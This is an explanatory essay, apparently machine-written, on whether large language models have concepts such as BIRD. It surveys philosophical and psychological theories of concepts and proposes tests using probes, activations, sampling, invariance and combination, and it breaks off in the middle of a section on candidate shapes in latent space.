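# Whether language models have concepts, and how to test it

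## What a concept is and what a language model stores

A concept is what a mind uses to sort things into kinds and to think about them. Philosophers write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words. BIRD is the concept, "bird" is the English word for it, and the extension of BIRD is the set of all birds. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network has concepts or only processes the words for them.

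Suppose a chatbot gives a good definition of "bird", lists forty species, and explains why penguins count and bats don't. Most people would credit a child who did this with the concept BIRD. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), think the network probably deserves some of the same credit, since it likely captures important aspects of meaning. *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's work on concepts, disagrees on the grounds that the network processes only linguistic form and lacks the experiential systems that human concepts connect to. Shea replies in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that one can see a deep difference between people and current chatbots here without making that kind of connection a requirement for having concepts. Language-processing researchers were also divided in a 2022 survey cited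 in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

More conversation with a chatbot won't settle whether it has a concept, because it can define the concept correctly and still misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no classifications wrong (guessing would get half wrong) and failed about 40% of the time when it had to write or edit an example. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there is little reason to expect the same rates from current ones. The argument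 behind the experiment holds up better. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a network can go wrong in ways that no person does, its correct definition of BIRD is much weaker evidence that it has the concept than a child's would be. A talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), makes the broader claim that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

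### Particular, ability or body of information

Part of the disagreement is about what sort of thing a concept is. According to *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence's (2023) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, a particular item in the head that is somewhat like a word. On this view, the concept of a bird stands for birds and recurs as a part of many different thoughts. Two people thinking about birds have two tokens (instances) of one type, just as two printed copies of "chair" are two tokens of one word.

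Other philosophers, Michael Dummett among them, hold that BIRD is an ability: to tell birds from other things, and to draw the right inferences about them. Dummett's complaint against inner representations is that they explain nothing. If the word "bird" needs something to give it meaning, so does an inner symbol for birds, and the regress has only begun. Defenders of representations answer that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which reusable parts would explain and a collection of abilities would not. They add that the abilities themselves need explaining, probably by representations. (There is also a view on which concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. On that view the question becomes whether a system grasps BIRD, and one still has to decide what would count as grasping it.)

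Psychologists often use "concept" more loosely, to mean a body of information. Hampton, in *Concepts in human adults*, describes studying the concept of a cat in this sense by asking a sample of competent English speakers what they know about cats and keeping whatever most of them mention. On this definition, people cannot all be wrong about cats at once, whereas they can if the concept is defined by experts or an encyclopaedia.

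The choice between these views affects how to test for a concept. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is an ability, and the test measures that ability, LOOK-UP understands falling better. If understanding depends on what a system has inside, EQUATION understands it better, because it represents how distance depends on time and the table doesn't. A large enough table of bird facts would be another case like LOOK-UP. So a tester who regards BIRD as an ability can test behaviour alone, provided the behaviour is varied enough. A tester who regards BIRD as a particular has to find it inside the network. One who regards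 it as a body of information also has to look inside, but has no reason to expect everything about birds to be in one place.

### What BIRD might be made of

The oldest theory is that concepts are definitions. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, an earlier handbook chapter with the same title, explain that a person would classify an animal as a BIRD by checking it against each constituent of the concept, and one failure would rule it out. A person would learn the concept by putting those constituents together. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, describes the theory algebraically. Each concept pairs a set of properties with the set of things that have them all, so ANIMAL sits above BIRD in a lattice because it requires fewer properties and covers more things. But two thousand years of effort have produced hardly any definitions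 that everyone accepts. Even defining BACHELOR as "unmarried man" is disputed, because the definition fits the Pope. BIRD suits the theory better than most everyday concepts do, since birds are exceptional in having several necessary features that distinguish them, as Hampton (2024) notes in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*. PREDATOR seems much harder to define (it is unclear, for example, whether robins count because they eat worms), so a clear result for BIRD may not hold for PREDATOR.

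Definitions also leave typicality unexplained. People say that robins are better examples of birds than chickens are, and they confirm "a robin is a bird" faster and with fewer mistakes. Familiarity can't fully explain this, since people rate nightingales as typical birds even though few have encountered one. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found across six experiments that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. On the prototype theory that grew out of this work, BIRD encodes attributes that birds tend to have, each with a weight, and an animal is a bird if its total passes a threshold. For example, if feathers are worth 4 points, egg-laying 2, flight 2 and song 1, and the threshold is 5, then a robin scores 9, a penguin 6 and a bat 2. The robin and the penguin both count as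 birds, though the penguin passes only narrowly.

According to exemplar theory, a close rival, people store particular birds instead of a summary, such as the pigeon on the windowsill or last year's turkey, and compare each new animal with those. Otsuka gives a simple measure for such comparisons, which weights the difference between two things on each relevant attribute and adds up the results.

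distance(a, b) = w₁·|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + w₂·|x₂(a) − x₂(b)| + …

It is hard to tell in practice whether people are using a prototype or exemplars. In a 1968 experiment that Hampton recounts, Posner and Keele trained people on distorted versions of random dot patterns. The learners then easily classified the original patterns, which they had never seen. This looks like evidence of a stored average, but the learners could also have relied on stored examples, since many of those are close to the average pattern. An emu would be a better test because it is far from the average bird but close to one remembered ostrich.

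Similarity of either kind is a poor guide when looks mislead. If a surgeon makes a dog look like a raccoon, most people, including children, still call it a dog. The theory theory handles such cases well. It holds that BIRD belongs to a rough folk biology in which some hidden nature makes a thing a bird and feathers are only a sign of it. But people's theories can be very thin, and people don't apply them consistently. In Lance Rips's 1989 study, participants leaned towards "bird" for a bird that toxic waste had left looking like an insect but that still produced normal bird offspring. In a study that Hampton covers, most college students judged that such a creature had turned into an insect.

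Conceptual atomists, the best known of whom is Jerry Fodor, think a concept such as BIRD is a symbol with no parts, which means birds because of a causal link with birds. A bat at dusk may trigger the symbol by mistake, but the symbol still means birds, perhaps because its function is to respond to birds. Atomism allows people to have a concept while being badly wrong about the thing. People who thought the plague was divine punishment were still thinking about the plague. But a symbol without structure doesn't help explain why people judge robins to be more typical birds than chickens. Fodor also concluded that nearly all such concepts, including CARBURETOR, are innate, though Margolis and Laurence think an atomist can avoid that conclusion.

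Conceptual role theorists hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, rather than from its relation to the world, as atomists hold. BIRD means what it does because it implies ANIMAL, rules out MAMMAL, is associated with EGG and NEST, and has many other such relations. Piantadosi and Hill rely on this theory in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. It gives them a reason to expect meaning in a system trained only on text, since text is full of evidence about how concepts relate. They also conclude that a model's architecture, training data and objective can't settle whether it has meanings, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list some familiar worries about the theory. If every relation counts, any new belief about birds changes BIRD. And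 in the philosopher Ned Block's original version, concepts mediate between the senses and action, a role they don't obviously have in a text predictor. Whether BIRD also needs some tie to actual birds is a separate question, known as the grounding problem.

On the last theory, a concept is a region in a space of qualities, an idea best known from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. If the dimensions are body size, wing length and pitch of call, for example, each animal is a point and BIRD is a region, with the robin deep inside it and the penguin near the edge. Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks. Margolis and Laurence explain it using a network with three internal nodes, where the space is a cube with one axis for each node's activity. On Churchland's early account, nearby points in this space have similar contents. Margolis and Laurence object that nearby points are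 similar in meaning only if something has already determined what the axes mean.

None of these theories is generally accepted. Pluralists think BIRD has several structures at once, for instance a prototype for quick judgements and a theory for careful ones. Edouard Machery thinks prototypes, theories and the other proposed structures have so little in common that psychologists should drop the notion of a concept. Testers can stay out of this dispute, but because of it they should not treat evidence that a network lacks a prototype of BIRD as evidence that it lacks the concept.

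### Inside the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and produces text by adding a token and repeating. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the same for "crane" wherever the word occurs. Many layers then update that list in turn, each adding information from the surrounding text through a mechanism called attention, so "crane" soon has a different list after a passage about marshes than after one about scaffolding. The list for a token at a particular layer is called an activation.

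A language model's training objective does not fully describe what the network learned to do to meet it. The objective in the first and longest phase of training is to predict tokens. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else.

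Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose they contained three, and that one layer gave these for the last word of "I saw a robin", "I saw a penguin" and "I saw a bat":

| Word | Activation | 2 × first number − third number |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 1.7 |
| penguin | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| bat | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.0 |

Each activation is a point in a cube, which is the latent space of this toy layer. A real latent space has as many dimensions as the activation has numbers. The axes have no labels, and in a trained network a single number seldom has a meaning as clear as "flies", which the second number here might seem to represent. Whether birds lie close together in latent space depends on how distance is measured. By Otsuka's measure with equal weights, the robin is 1.2 from the penguin and 1.0 from the bat. If the first number is given three times the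 weight, the distances become 1.8 and 2.6, so the robin is closer to the penguin.

A probe is a small classifier that learns suitable weights from labelled examples. In the toy case it might learn the rule in the right-hand column and count anything above 0.5 as a bird. This rule defines a plane through the cube, and the region for BIRD is everything on one side of it.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To find out, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Millière and Buckner illustrate both steps with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are" rather than "is". A probe can read from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. When experimenters erased that information from one model, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been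 using the information. For the toy penguin, researchers would lower the first number from 0.6 to 0.1, which changes the score to −0.1, and see whether the model still mentions feathers and eggs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that two differently built networks can have activations with similar geometry while responding to different properties of the input, so a match between internal states and the world doesn't show that a network represents the world.

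### Different theories, different tests

If BIRD is a definition, membership is all or nothing, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. A probe for the concept should put both clearly on the same side, with very few scores in between. If BIRD is a prototype, scores should fall from robin through chicken to penguin, roughly in line with human ratings of typicality. The scores of 1.7 and 0.9 in the table seem to support the prototype view.

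Graded typicality ratings are little or no evidence that a category has a blurred boundary. As Hampton points out, some British citizens are more typical than others, yet citizenship has a legal definition. People also rate whales as more typical of fish than their membership warrants, and seahorses as less typical. A probe score that changes gradually from one example to the next may therefore be tracking typicality even if the concept's boundary is sharp. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), tested the boundary more directly. Thirty Princeton undergraduates judged category membership in two separate sessions, while another group of 24 rated typicality. The thirty agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but on bookends they disagreed with each other and often reversed their own earlier answers. One could run the same test on a network by asking one yes-or-no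 question in many wordings and counting the reversals. BIRD should produce few reversals, and PREDATOR should produce more because it has borderline cases such as robins, which eat worms.

The other theories call for different tests. An exemplar theorist would test the model with an emu, and a theory theorist would use a bird disfigured by toxic waste. A conceptual role theorist would measure the whole pattern of relations among BIRD, ANIMAL, EGG and other concepts, since no single activation matters much on that theory.

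Atomism implies the strictest test. If BIRD is a symbol, then each thought about birds contains a token of the same type ("token" here means an instance, as in philosophy, not a piece of text). The same item should therefore appear when a model processes "the bird sang" and "she roasted the bird". Whole activations will almost never match across sentences, because attention mixes the context into them, so an atomist has to look for a component that stays fixed while the rest varies. How similar that component must be across contexts, and how much this similarity should count relative to producing good examples of birds or combining BIRD with PREDATOR, depends on the criteria the tester adopts before looking.

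## Choosing the criteria for having a concept

Researchers have written several lists of what concepts must be or do, each for a different purpose. Jerry Fodor wrote his to judge theories of the human mind, the philosopher Colin Allen wrote his for animals, and the computer scientist Chen Shani wrote hers to compare branches of mathematics. A requirement that suits one of these purposes can be useless or unfair for a trained network.

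### Fodor's five conditions

In his 1998 book *Concepts*, Fodor set out five conditions that he considered non-negotiable. For BIRD they come to this:

1. BIRD is a particular item in the mind, with causes and effects there.
2. BIRD applies to things in the world. Robins fall under it and bats don't.
3. BIRD is a part of thoughts and of more complex concepts, which get their content from their parts.
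4. People learn a good many of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public. If two people both have BIRD, they have tokens of the same type.

Keil and Wilson (2000) explain in *The Concept Concept* that Fodor's target was conceptual role theory, in a broad sense that included prototypes and definitions. He thought it had misled most of cognitive science, and he used the conditions against its various versions. For example, he argued that prototypes, though widely shared, fail the condition about parts, because the prototype of a complex concept doesn't follow from the prototypes of its parts. Definitions would combine well enough, but too few concepts have them. Keil and Wilson doubt that Fodor's own theory meets the conditions either. He held that very few people in history have had concepts of natural kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that concepts be widely shared.

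These are conditions on a theory of concepts, but a tester has to judge a particular network. The learning condition is about people's whole stock of concepts, so it doesn't help decide whether one system has BIRD, and publicity concerns pairs of minds. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns the conditions into tests for image-recognition networks. It leaves out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn, and treats publicity as part of a test of whether the network labels things as people do. The other conditions apply more directly to a single network.

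### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that whoever can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". This is called the generality constraint, and Fodor's "systematicity" is much the same idea. For example, someone who can think that the owl is a bird and that the shark is a predator can therefore think that the owl is a predator. She can also think that the shark is a bird, even if she doesn't believe it. The constraint is appealing because if someone could think "the owl is a bird" only as a single unit, there would be little reason to say that BIRD was a part of the thought.

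Evans offered the constraint as a guide for theories of human thought, and conceded that it may be an ideal that real thinking only roughly meets. Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp have since used versions of it to decide which creatures have conceptual thought, which requires a more exact wording. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, identify three things this wording must specify.

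Stating the generality constraint precisely requires three choices. The first is what sort of ability the thinker needs. Camp requires that the thinker be able to have the new thought without any particular stimulus to prompt it. The second is what it takes to entertain a thought. Understanding a sentence might be enough, or the thinker might have to grasp what would make the sentence true, a standard that, according to Charles Travis, ordinary people fail to meet for many of their thoughts. The third is which recombinations count and how many of them the thinker must manage. Evans wanted to exclude category mistakes such as "Caesar is prime", and Carruthers requires only some of the remaining recombinations. The constraint becomes implausible even for people if all three choices are strict, and trivial if all three are lenient.

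Whether a language model counts as having concepts depends almost entirely on which criteria are chosen. A chatbot will write "the shark is a bird" or "Caesar is a prime number" if asked. If writing a grammatical sentence counts as entertaining a thought, chatbots satisfy the generality constraint for practically every noun in the dictionary. In a more useful test, the tester would ask the model what would follow if the sentence were true (the shark would have feathers and breathe air), and would use many pairs of words that are unlikely to occur together in its training text. The tester would also have to decide beforehand how many right answers are enough, since people wouldn't get all of them right either.

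### Criteria for animals

Animals can't define their concepts in words, so researchers who study them need criteria that don't rely on language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these researchers often use "concept" when an animal's responses generalise across a whole category. Many philosophers and psychologists require more, such as a representation that can be used in deliberate thinking. English speakers, for instance, hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but they don't need that kind of representation of /r/ to do so. Similarly, a probe that separates birds from other things in a network's activations may have found a category that the network can't use for anything else.

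Allen also asks for more. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he proposed that one may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs, detects some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learns to do better as a result. He argued that an animal can't notice its own mistake without some internal standard to compare its present perception with, and that this standard deserves to be called a concept. Allen offered these conditions as good evidence for a concept, not as a definition of having one. He compared them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is a good reason to suspect murder but isn't part of what murder is.

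Donald Davidson's criterion was much stricter than Allen's. He held that nobody can have a belief about cats without the concept of a belief, including the idea that beliefs can be false, and that having this concept requires language. On his view, a dog barking up a tree doesn't believe that a cat is there.

Language models have the language that Davidson thought animals lacked, and Allen's conditions are easy to adapt to them. A tester could have a model sort two hundred animals into birds and non-birds, ask it to check its answers, and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. The second count matters because a model may change an answer only because being asked to check suggests a mistake. The tester could then see whether the model does better with new animals later in the same conversation. Allen's argument for an internal standard is harder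 to apply to models. When a model rereads its answers, it may just be classifying the animals again in response to a differently worded prompt, and the two attempts will sometimes disagree even if it has no standard to check against.

### Shani's thirteen operations

In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) starts from what intelligent systems do with concepts and leaves open what concepts are. She lists thirteen operations that recur in research on animals, people and AI, but doesn't claim the list is complete. Her example is ZEBRA, though the operations apply equally to BIRD.

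| Operation | Input and output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | items → concept | keeping the feathers that many birds share and ignoring which garden each was in |
| Analogy | two concepts → relation | BIRD is to NEST as BEE is to HIVE |
| Categorization | item → concept | counting a new animal at the zoo as a bird |
| Communication | concept, agent → concept | "bird" calls up the same concept in speaker and listener |
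| Composition | concepts, relation → concept | forming PREDATORY BIRD from PREDATOR and BIRD |
| Contextualization | concept, context → shifted meaning | reading "early bird" as a person who gets up early |
| Discrimination | item, two concepts → yes or no | telling a bird from a bat |
| Generalization | concept, new item → yes or no | applying BIRD to an unfamiliar species |
| Grounding | concept, something outside → degree | connecting BIRD with the sight and sound of birds |
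| Inference | knowledge → knowledge | concluding that a wren lays eggs because it is a bird |
| Learning | data → concept | acquiring BIRD from picture books |
| Similarity | two concepts → degree | judging BIRD closer to REPTILE than to MUSHROOM |
| Revision | concept, evidence → concept | ceasing to count bats as birds |

Shani then rates ten mathematical frameworks on how naturally each expresses each operation. An operation gets the top rating if the framework has a standard construction for it that needs few extra assumptions. Geometry and probability get the most top ratings, with five each, while graphs and game theory get one each. These are her judgements, and other people might rate some operations differently. An important pattern for testing networks is that no framework gets the top rating for both composition and change of meaning with context. Logic, algebra and category theory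 (the mathematics of structure-preserving mappings) get it for composition, while probability and dynamical systems (the mathematics of states that evolve over time) get it for change of meaning with context. Geometry, the usual language for directions and regions in latent space, gets the middle rating for both, and the lowest for grounding, inference and communication.

To test how much the choice of framework matters in practice, Shani turned nine frameworks into procedures for sorting words into categories and compared the results with human judgements on up to 952 items. She left out game theory, which has no natural way to categorise. Her version of optimisation, a probe trained on labels, put 83% of new items in the right category. Two other methods that used labels were a probabilistic classifier, which reached 80%, and logical rules based on necessary and sufficient features, which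 reached only 55%. Among the methods without labels, clustering by distance in latent space did best, matching 61% of items when its clusters were paired as well as possible with the human categories. Clustering by distance in a graph of word meanings reached 55%, a lattice of shared features 39%, and a comparison based on category theory 25%.

Shani notes that the two best methods that don't use labels, geometry and graphs, are the ones she had rated as natural for categorisation. This is weak support for the ratings, because graphs scored only slightly higher than the dynamical method (0.552 to 0.541). The methods also used different data and covered different sets of words, and for reasons like these she does not treat the scores as a ranking.

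The nine methods disagreed most about "crowbar". In the human data it is a carpenter's tool, but all four methods that used a language model's activations grouped it with the birds. The network had processed the word in pieces, and the average activation for the pieces was close to that for "crow". The cosine similarity between these two activations, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, was 0.735, while no other tool scored above 0.32. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "crowbar" were birds. The agreement among the four methods was weak evidence, because they all had the same input. A test of BIRD that used only clear cases, such as robins and hammers, would have missed this error.

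### Sampling

A system that has BIRD should be able to come up with birds. The sampling criterion treats a concept c as a probability distribution p(x | c) over possible examples x, from which the system can draw. Most of the draws should be valid. Mancoridis and colleagues represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. Weighting f by how often the system produces each example gives a score:

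validity = Σ p(x | c) · f(x)

Suppose one system always answers "robin", while another answers "robin" 40% of the time, "penguin" 30%, "owl" 20% and "bat" 10%. The first has a validity of 1.0 and the second 0.9, yet the second is the better candidate for having BIRD, since the first may have learned only one word. The criterion should therefore also measure variety, for example by counting the different valid birds in a hundred draws.

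The idea that categories are distributions comes from models of human cognition. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, found a way to sample such a distribution without asking anyone to state a probability. A participant compares the current object x with an altered version x′ and decides which to keep, and the choice becomes the starting point for the next round. Suppose that people keep the altered version with probability

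p(x′ | c) / (p(x′ | c) + p(x | c))

Then, over many rounds, each object x turns up with a frequency close to p(x | c). Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used a related idea in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) to explain how people can learn a concept from a single example. Their model represented each handwritten character as a simple program that could have produced it. Running such a program gives new examples, as Parab points out in *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026). The idea has since appeared in the evaluation of language models, where a prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes concepts as "generative categories", meaning that someone who knows the rule can recognise or produce valid examples.

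None of Shani's thirteen operations, however, takes a concept and produces an example of it. Generalization comes closest, but it only decides whether a given item fits the concept. Her paper does mention sampling, as one of the standard constructions of probability theory. There is a fair case for omitting example production from a general list, because many people can recognise a nightingale's song without being able to imitate it, and pigeons can't list examples.

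That excuse doesn't apply to a language model, which is built to produce text. Sampling also requires more information than sorting. If we know p(x | c) for several rival concepts and how common each concept is, we can use Bayes' rule to build a classifier, but we can't work out from a yes-or-no classifier which birds a system would produce. Failure to produce valid examples of birds should therefore count heavily against a language model having the concept, while success should count for less because its training text contains many lists of birds.

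Even a very long list of correct examples doesn't settle which concept produced it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take this point from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. A thousand correct examples of birds fit the concept BIRD, but they also fit a concept that covers all birds plus any bat born after 2040. They conclude that fixed benchmarks can't by themselves establish that a model knows what words mean, and they propose testing whether it extends its rules correctly to new domains. Kripke's puzzle applies to people as well, so it is a reason to vary the tests rather than to doubt networks in particular.

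### Invariance

BIRD should stay the same whether the sentence is about migration or Sunday lunch. Let r(c, k) be the part of an activation that represents concept c in context k, and let K be a set of contexts that the tester has listed. The invariance criterion is that for any two contexts k and k′ in K,

distance(r(c, k), r(c, k′)) ≤ ε

where ε is small compared with the distance between BIRD and other concepts such as FISH. Without that comparison, a network that represented every word identically would get a perfect score.

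This criterion comes from work on abstraction, including Posner and Keele's experiment with dot patterns. Parab gives the example of HORSE, which covers horses of any breed, size and colour. Lovering and Pavlick recount an argument from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that requires stricter sameness. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "rabbits" expresses the same concept both times, not two similar ones. For language models, *Causality ≠ Invariance* states the requirement as independence from input format, so a representation should be the same whether it comes from an open-ended or a multiple-choice question.

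But Shani's list includes contextualization, which requires meaning to shift with context. A network that represented "bird" in "early bird" exactly as it does in "garden bird" would represent one of them wrongly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found in six families of models that context shifts each concept's representation differently. A tester therefore probably can't remove a context's effect by subtracting the same shift from every concept. The shifts are at least partly systematic, because their pattern in one model predicted the patterns in other models better than chance.

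The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science eases the conflict by reserving "concept" for the representation itself and calling the information that comes with it "conceptions". People planning to hunt birds and people thinking of keeping them as pets draw on different information, but they may be using the same concept. On this view, invariance applies only to the fixed component that an atomist would look for.

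It also applies only within K. For BIRD, K might reasonably include changes of grammar, topic, language and question format, and exclude idioms such as "early bird". The tester has to settle this list before seeing any results. Otherwise almost any network can pass, because the tester can explain away each failure as a legitimate change of meaning.

### Combination

For the combination criterion, a concept corresponds to a set of points in latent space. If R(c) is the set for concept c, then

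R(BIRD and PREDATOR) = R(BIRD) ∩ R(PREDATOR)

R(BIRD or PREDATOR) = R(BIRD) ∪ R(PREDATOR)

R(not BIRD) = all points outside R(BIRD)

With only a pigeon, an owl, a shark and a cow to sort, "and" should pick out the owl, "or" should pick out everything except the cow, and "not BIRD" should pick out the shark and the cow.

This criterion comes from Fodor's condition about parts and Evans's constraint in philosophy, and from psychological models of how people learn concepts as logical rules. Parab describes one such model, which Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008. In it, each concept is a rule that joins features with connectives such as "and" and "or". The learner uses Bayesian inference to find the rule that best explains the examples.

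Set operations cover only a small part of how people combine concepts. Keil and Wilson point out that they work for DEAD WHITE MALES, but ARCTIC BICYCLE brings to mind studded tyres, which are typical of neither the Arctic nor bicycles. Something made only of small parts may be enormous, even though something made only of plastic parts is plastic. "Bird predator" can mean a bird that hunts or an animal that hunts birds, and only the first meaning is the intersection of the two sets. So a network could pass the combination criterion without satisfying the generality constraint, which also covers thoughts that depend on which animal eats which.

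A network could also get the right answer without combining concepts. *From Found to Designed* (2026) warns that meaningful units inside a model may interact through learned associations rather than reusable rules. A model may have learned PREDATORY BIRD as a single concept because birds of prey are a common topic, so rarer pairs of concepts make a better test.

Each of the three criteria treats a concept as a different mathematical object: a distribution, a component of an activation or a set of points. One can convert between some of them. For example, counting everything with a high enough p(x | BIRD) as a bird turns the distribution into a set of examples, though it loses the difference between robins and penguins. But a network might use a different internal mechanism to pass each test. Anyone who claims that it has one concept of BIRD should check whether the component that stays fixed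 across contexts also defines the set of points, and whether changing that component changes which birds the model names.

### Grounding, revision and shared use

Some requirements are much harder to test in a network. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to test whether models' geographical concepts are abstract, whether they compose, and whether they are grounded in real-world knowledge. But knowing a lot about birds is not quite the same as having a concept that refers to them. Externalist theories, which are common in philosophy, hold that what a concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the thinker. In Hilary Putnam's example, two people are identical inside, but one lives where the rivers contain H₂O and the other where they contain a different liquid, so their thoughts about "water" are about different things. If that is right, a tester can't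 establish from activations alone that a network's BIRD refers to birds, and would also need to know where its training data came from. If the model accepts images, the tester can at least check whether it labels photographs of birds correctly.

Revision is a difficult criterion for a more practical reason. Training sets a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes activations), and these normally stay fixed while people use it. If a user tells a chatbot that zoologists have reclassified some animal, it may answer accordingly for the rest of the conversation, but in a new conversation it will give its old answer. This looks more like a concept in an unusual context than a revised concept. Further training does change the weights, but then the tester is comparing two networks, and is studying how training works as much as which concepts either network has. Allen's condition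 about learning from mistakes has the same problem.

Researchers can easily study whether networks share concepts with each other. Hu and colleagues found that models share both the geometry of their concepts and the way context changes it. But as "crowbar" shows, systems can agree because they share a flaw, and two networks that learned from much the same text could easily do so. It is harder to test whether a model shares a concept with people, because nobody can compare activations with thoughts directly, so a tester mostly has to compare behaviour. Someone also has to decide whose boundaries for the concept count. *From Found to Designed* notes that imposing human concepts on a model limits what it can discover, while concepts derived from the model may differ from ours. A tester can defer to zoologists about what counts as a BIRD, but there is no similar authority on what counts as a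 PREDATOR.

| Criterion | Can it be formalised? | Can it be tested in a trained network? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, as p(x given c) | Yes, from output alone | Which of many possible rules produced the examples (Barman and colleagues) |
| Invariance | Yes, given K and ε | Yes, by comparing activations | Proper shifts of meaning, and whether the network uses the fixed component |
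| Combination | Yes, as operations on sets | Yes, best with rare pairs | Roles, and new attributes such as studded tyres |
| Generality constraint | Only after settling its wording | Yes, on a fixed reading | Whether the concepts apply to anything |
| Causes and effects | Yes, as the effect of an intervention | Yes | Whether the item that has the effects is about birds |
| Detecting errors | Yes, as rates of correction | Yes, from output alone | Whether an internal standard exists |
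| Grounding | In part, as a degree of connection | In part, with images and facts about training | How concepts relate to each other |
| Revision | Yes, for example by Bayes' rule | With difficulty, since weights are fixed | Whether the concept was sound to begin with |
| Shared use | Yes, as a match between two systems | Between networks, yes; with people, mostly through behaviour | Whether what they share is correct |

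None of these criteria has a set threshold for having a concept. Fodor assumed that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) rejects that assumption and proposes a graded measure from information theory. Treating concept possession as a matter of degree suits most of the tests better, since they give numbers such as a validity of 0.9. A tester who still wants a yes or no could give people the same tests where possible and use their scores as the standard. For invariance and for combination in latent space, the numbers will also depend on which activations the tester measures.

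## Choosing what in the network to test, and the controls

A tester looking for BIRD has to decide which texts to use, which token and layer to read activations from, and what shape to look for among the resulting points. Each of these choices can change the result.

### Which texts and which token

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) showed this with mathematical concepts, whose relations are exact. For example, every tree is a graph, but not every graph is a tree. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts. Gangloff ran the texts through other models, took the activation at the last token of each text, averaged these activations for each concept, and subtracted the average over all concepts. These vectors tracked how closely two concepts are related, but not which one includes the other. If the vectors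 captured inclusion, texts about trees should score higher on GRAPH than texts about graphs score on TREE. This pattern held for only 54–59% of such pairs, which is statistically no better than guessing.

The models had the missing information. Gangloff also asked them whether an object belonged to a particular kind, and read the activation at the object's name, before the question named the kind. A difference of averages computed from these activations ranked members above non-members 82–89% of the time, against 44–52% for the original vectors. For BIRD, this would mean reading the activation at "penguin" in "Is a penguin a bird?" rather than at the end of an essay about birds. The activation at an essay's last token mostly helps the model predict how the text continues, which may have little to do with birds.

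A tester can also use the network's output vectors instead of its activations. Each token y in the vocabulary has one fixed output vector γ(y). To predict what follows a text x, the network compares these vectors with its final activation λ(x):

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adding the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Output vectors are convenient because "robin" has the same one in every context, but this also means they can't show whether BIRD stays the same across contexts. A word that the vocabulary splits into pieces has no output vector of its own.

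### Six candidate shapes

The activations for a few hundred sentences about different birds form a cloud of points in latent space. A tester can summarise the cloud by its average and spread, or fit a Gaussian distribution, which is densest at the average and thins out with distance. The Gaussian gives a density for any new activation, including one for a bird that wasn't in the sample.

To reduce the cloud to a direction, the tester subtracts the average activation for non-birds from the average for birds:

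d = mean(birds) − mean(non-birds)

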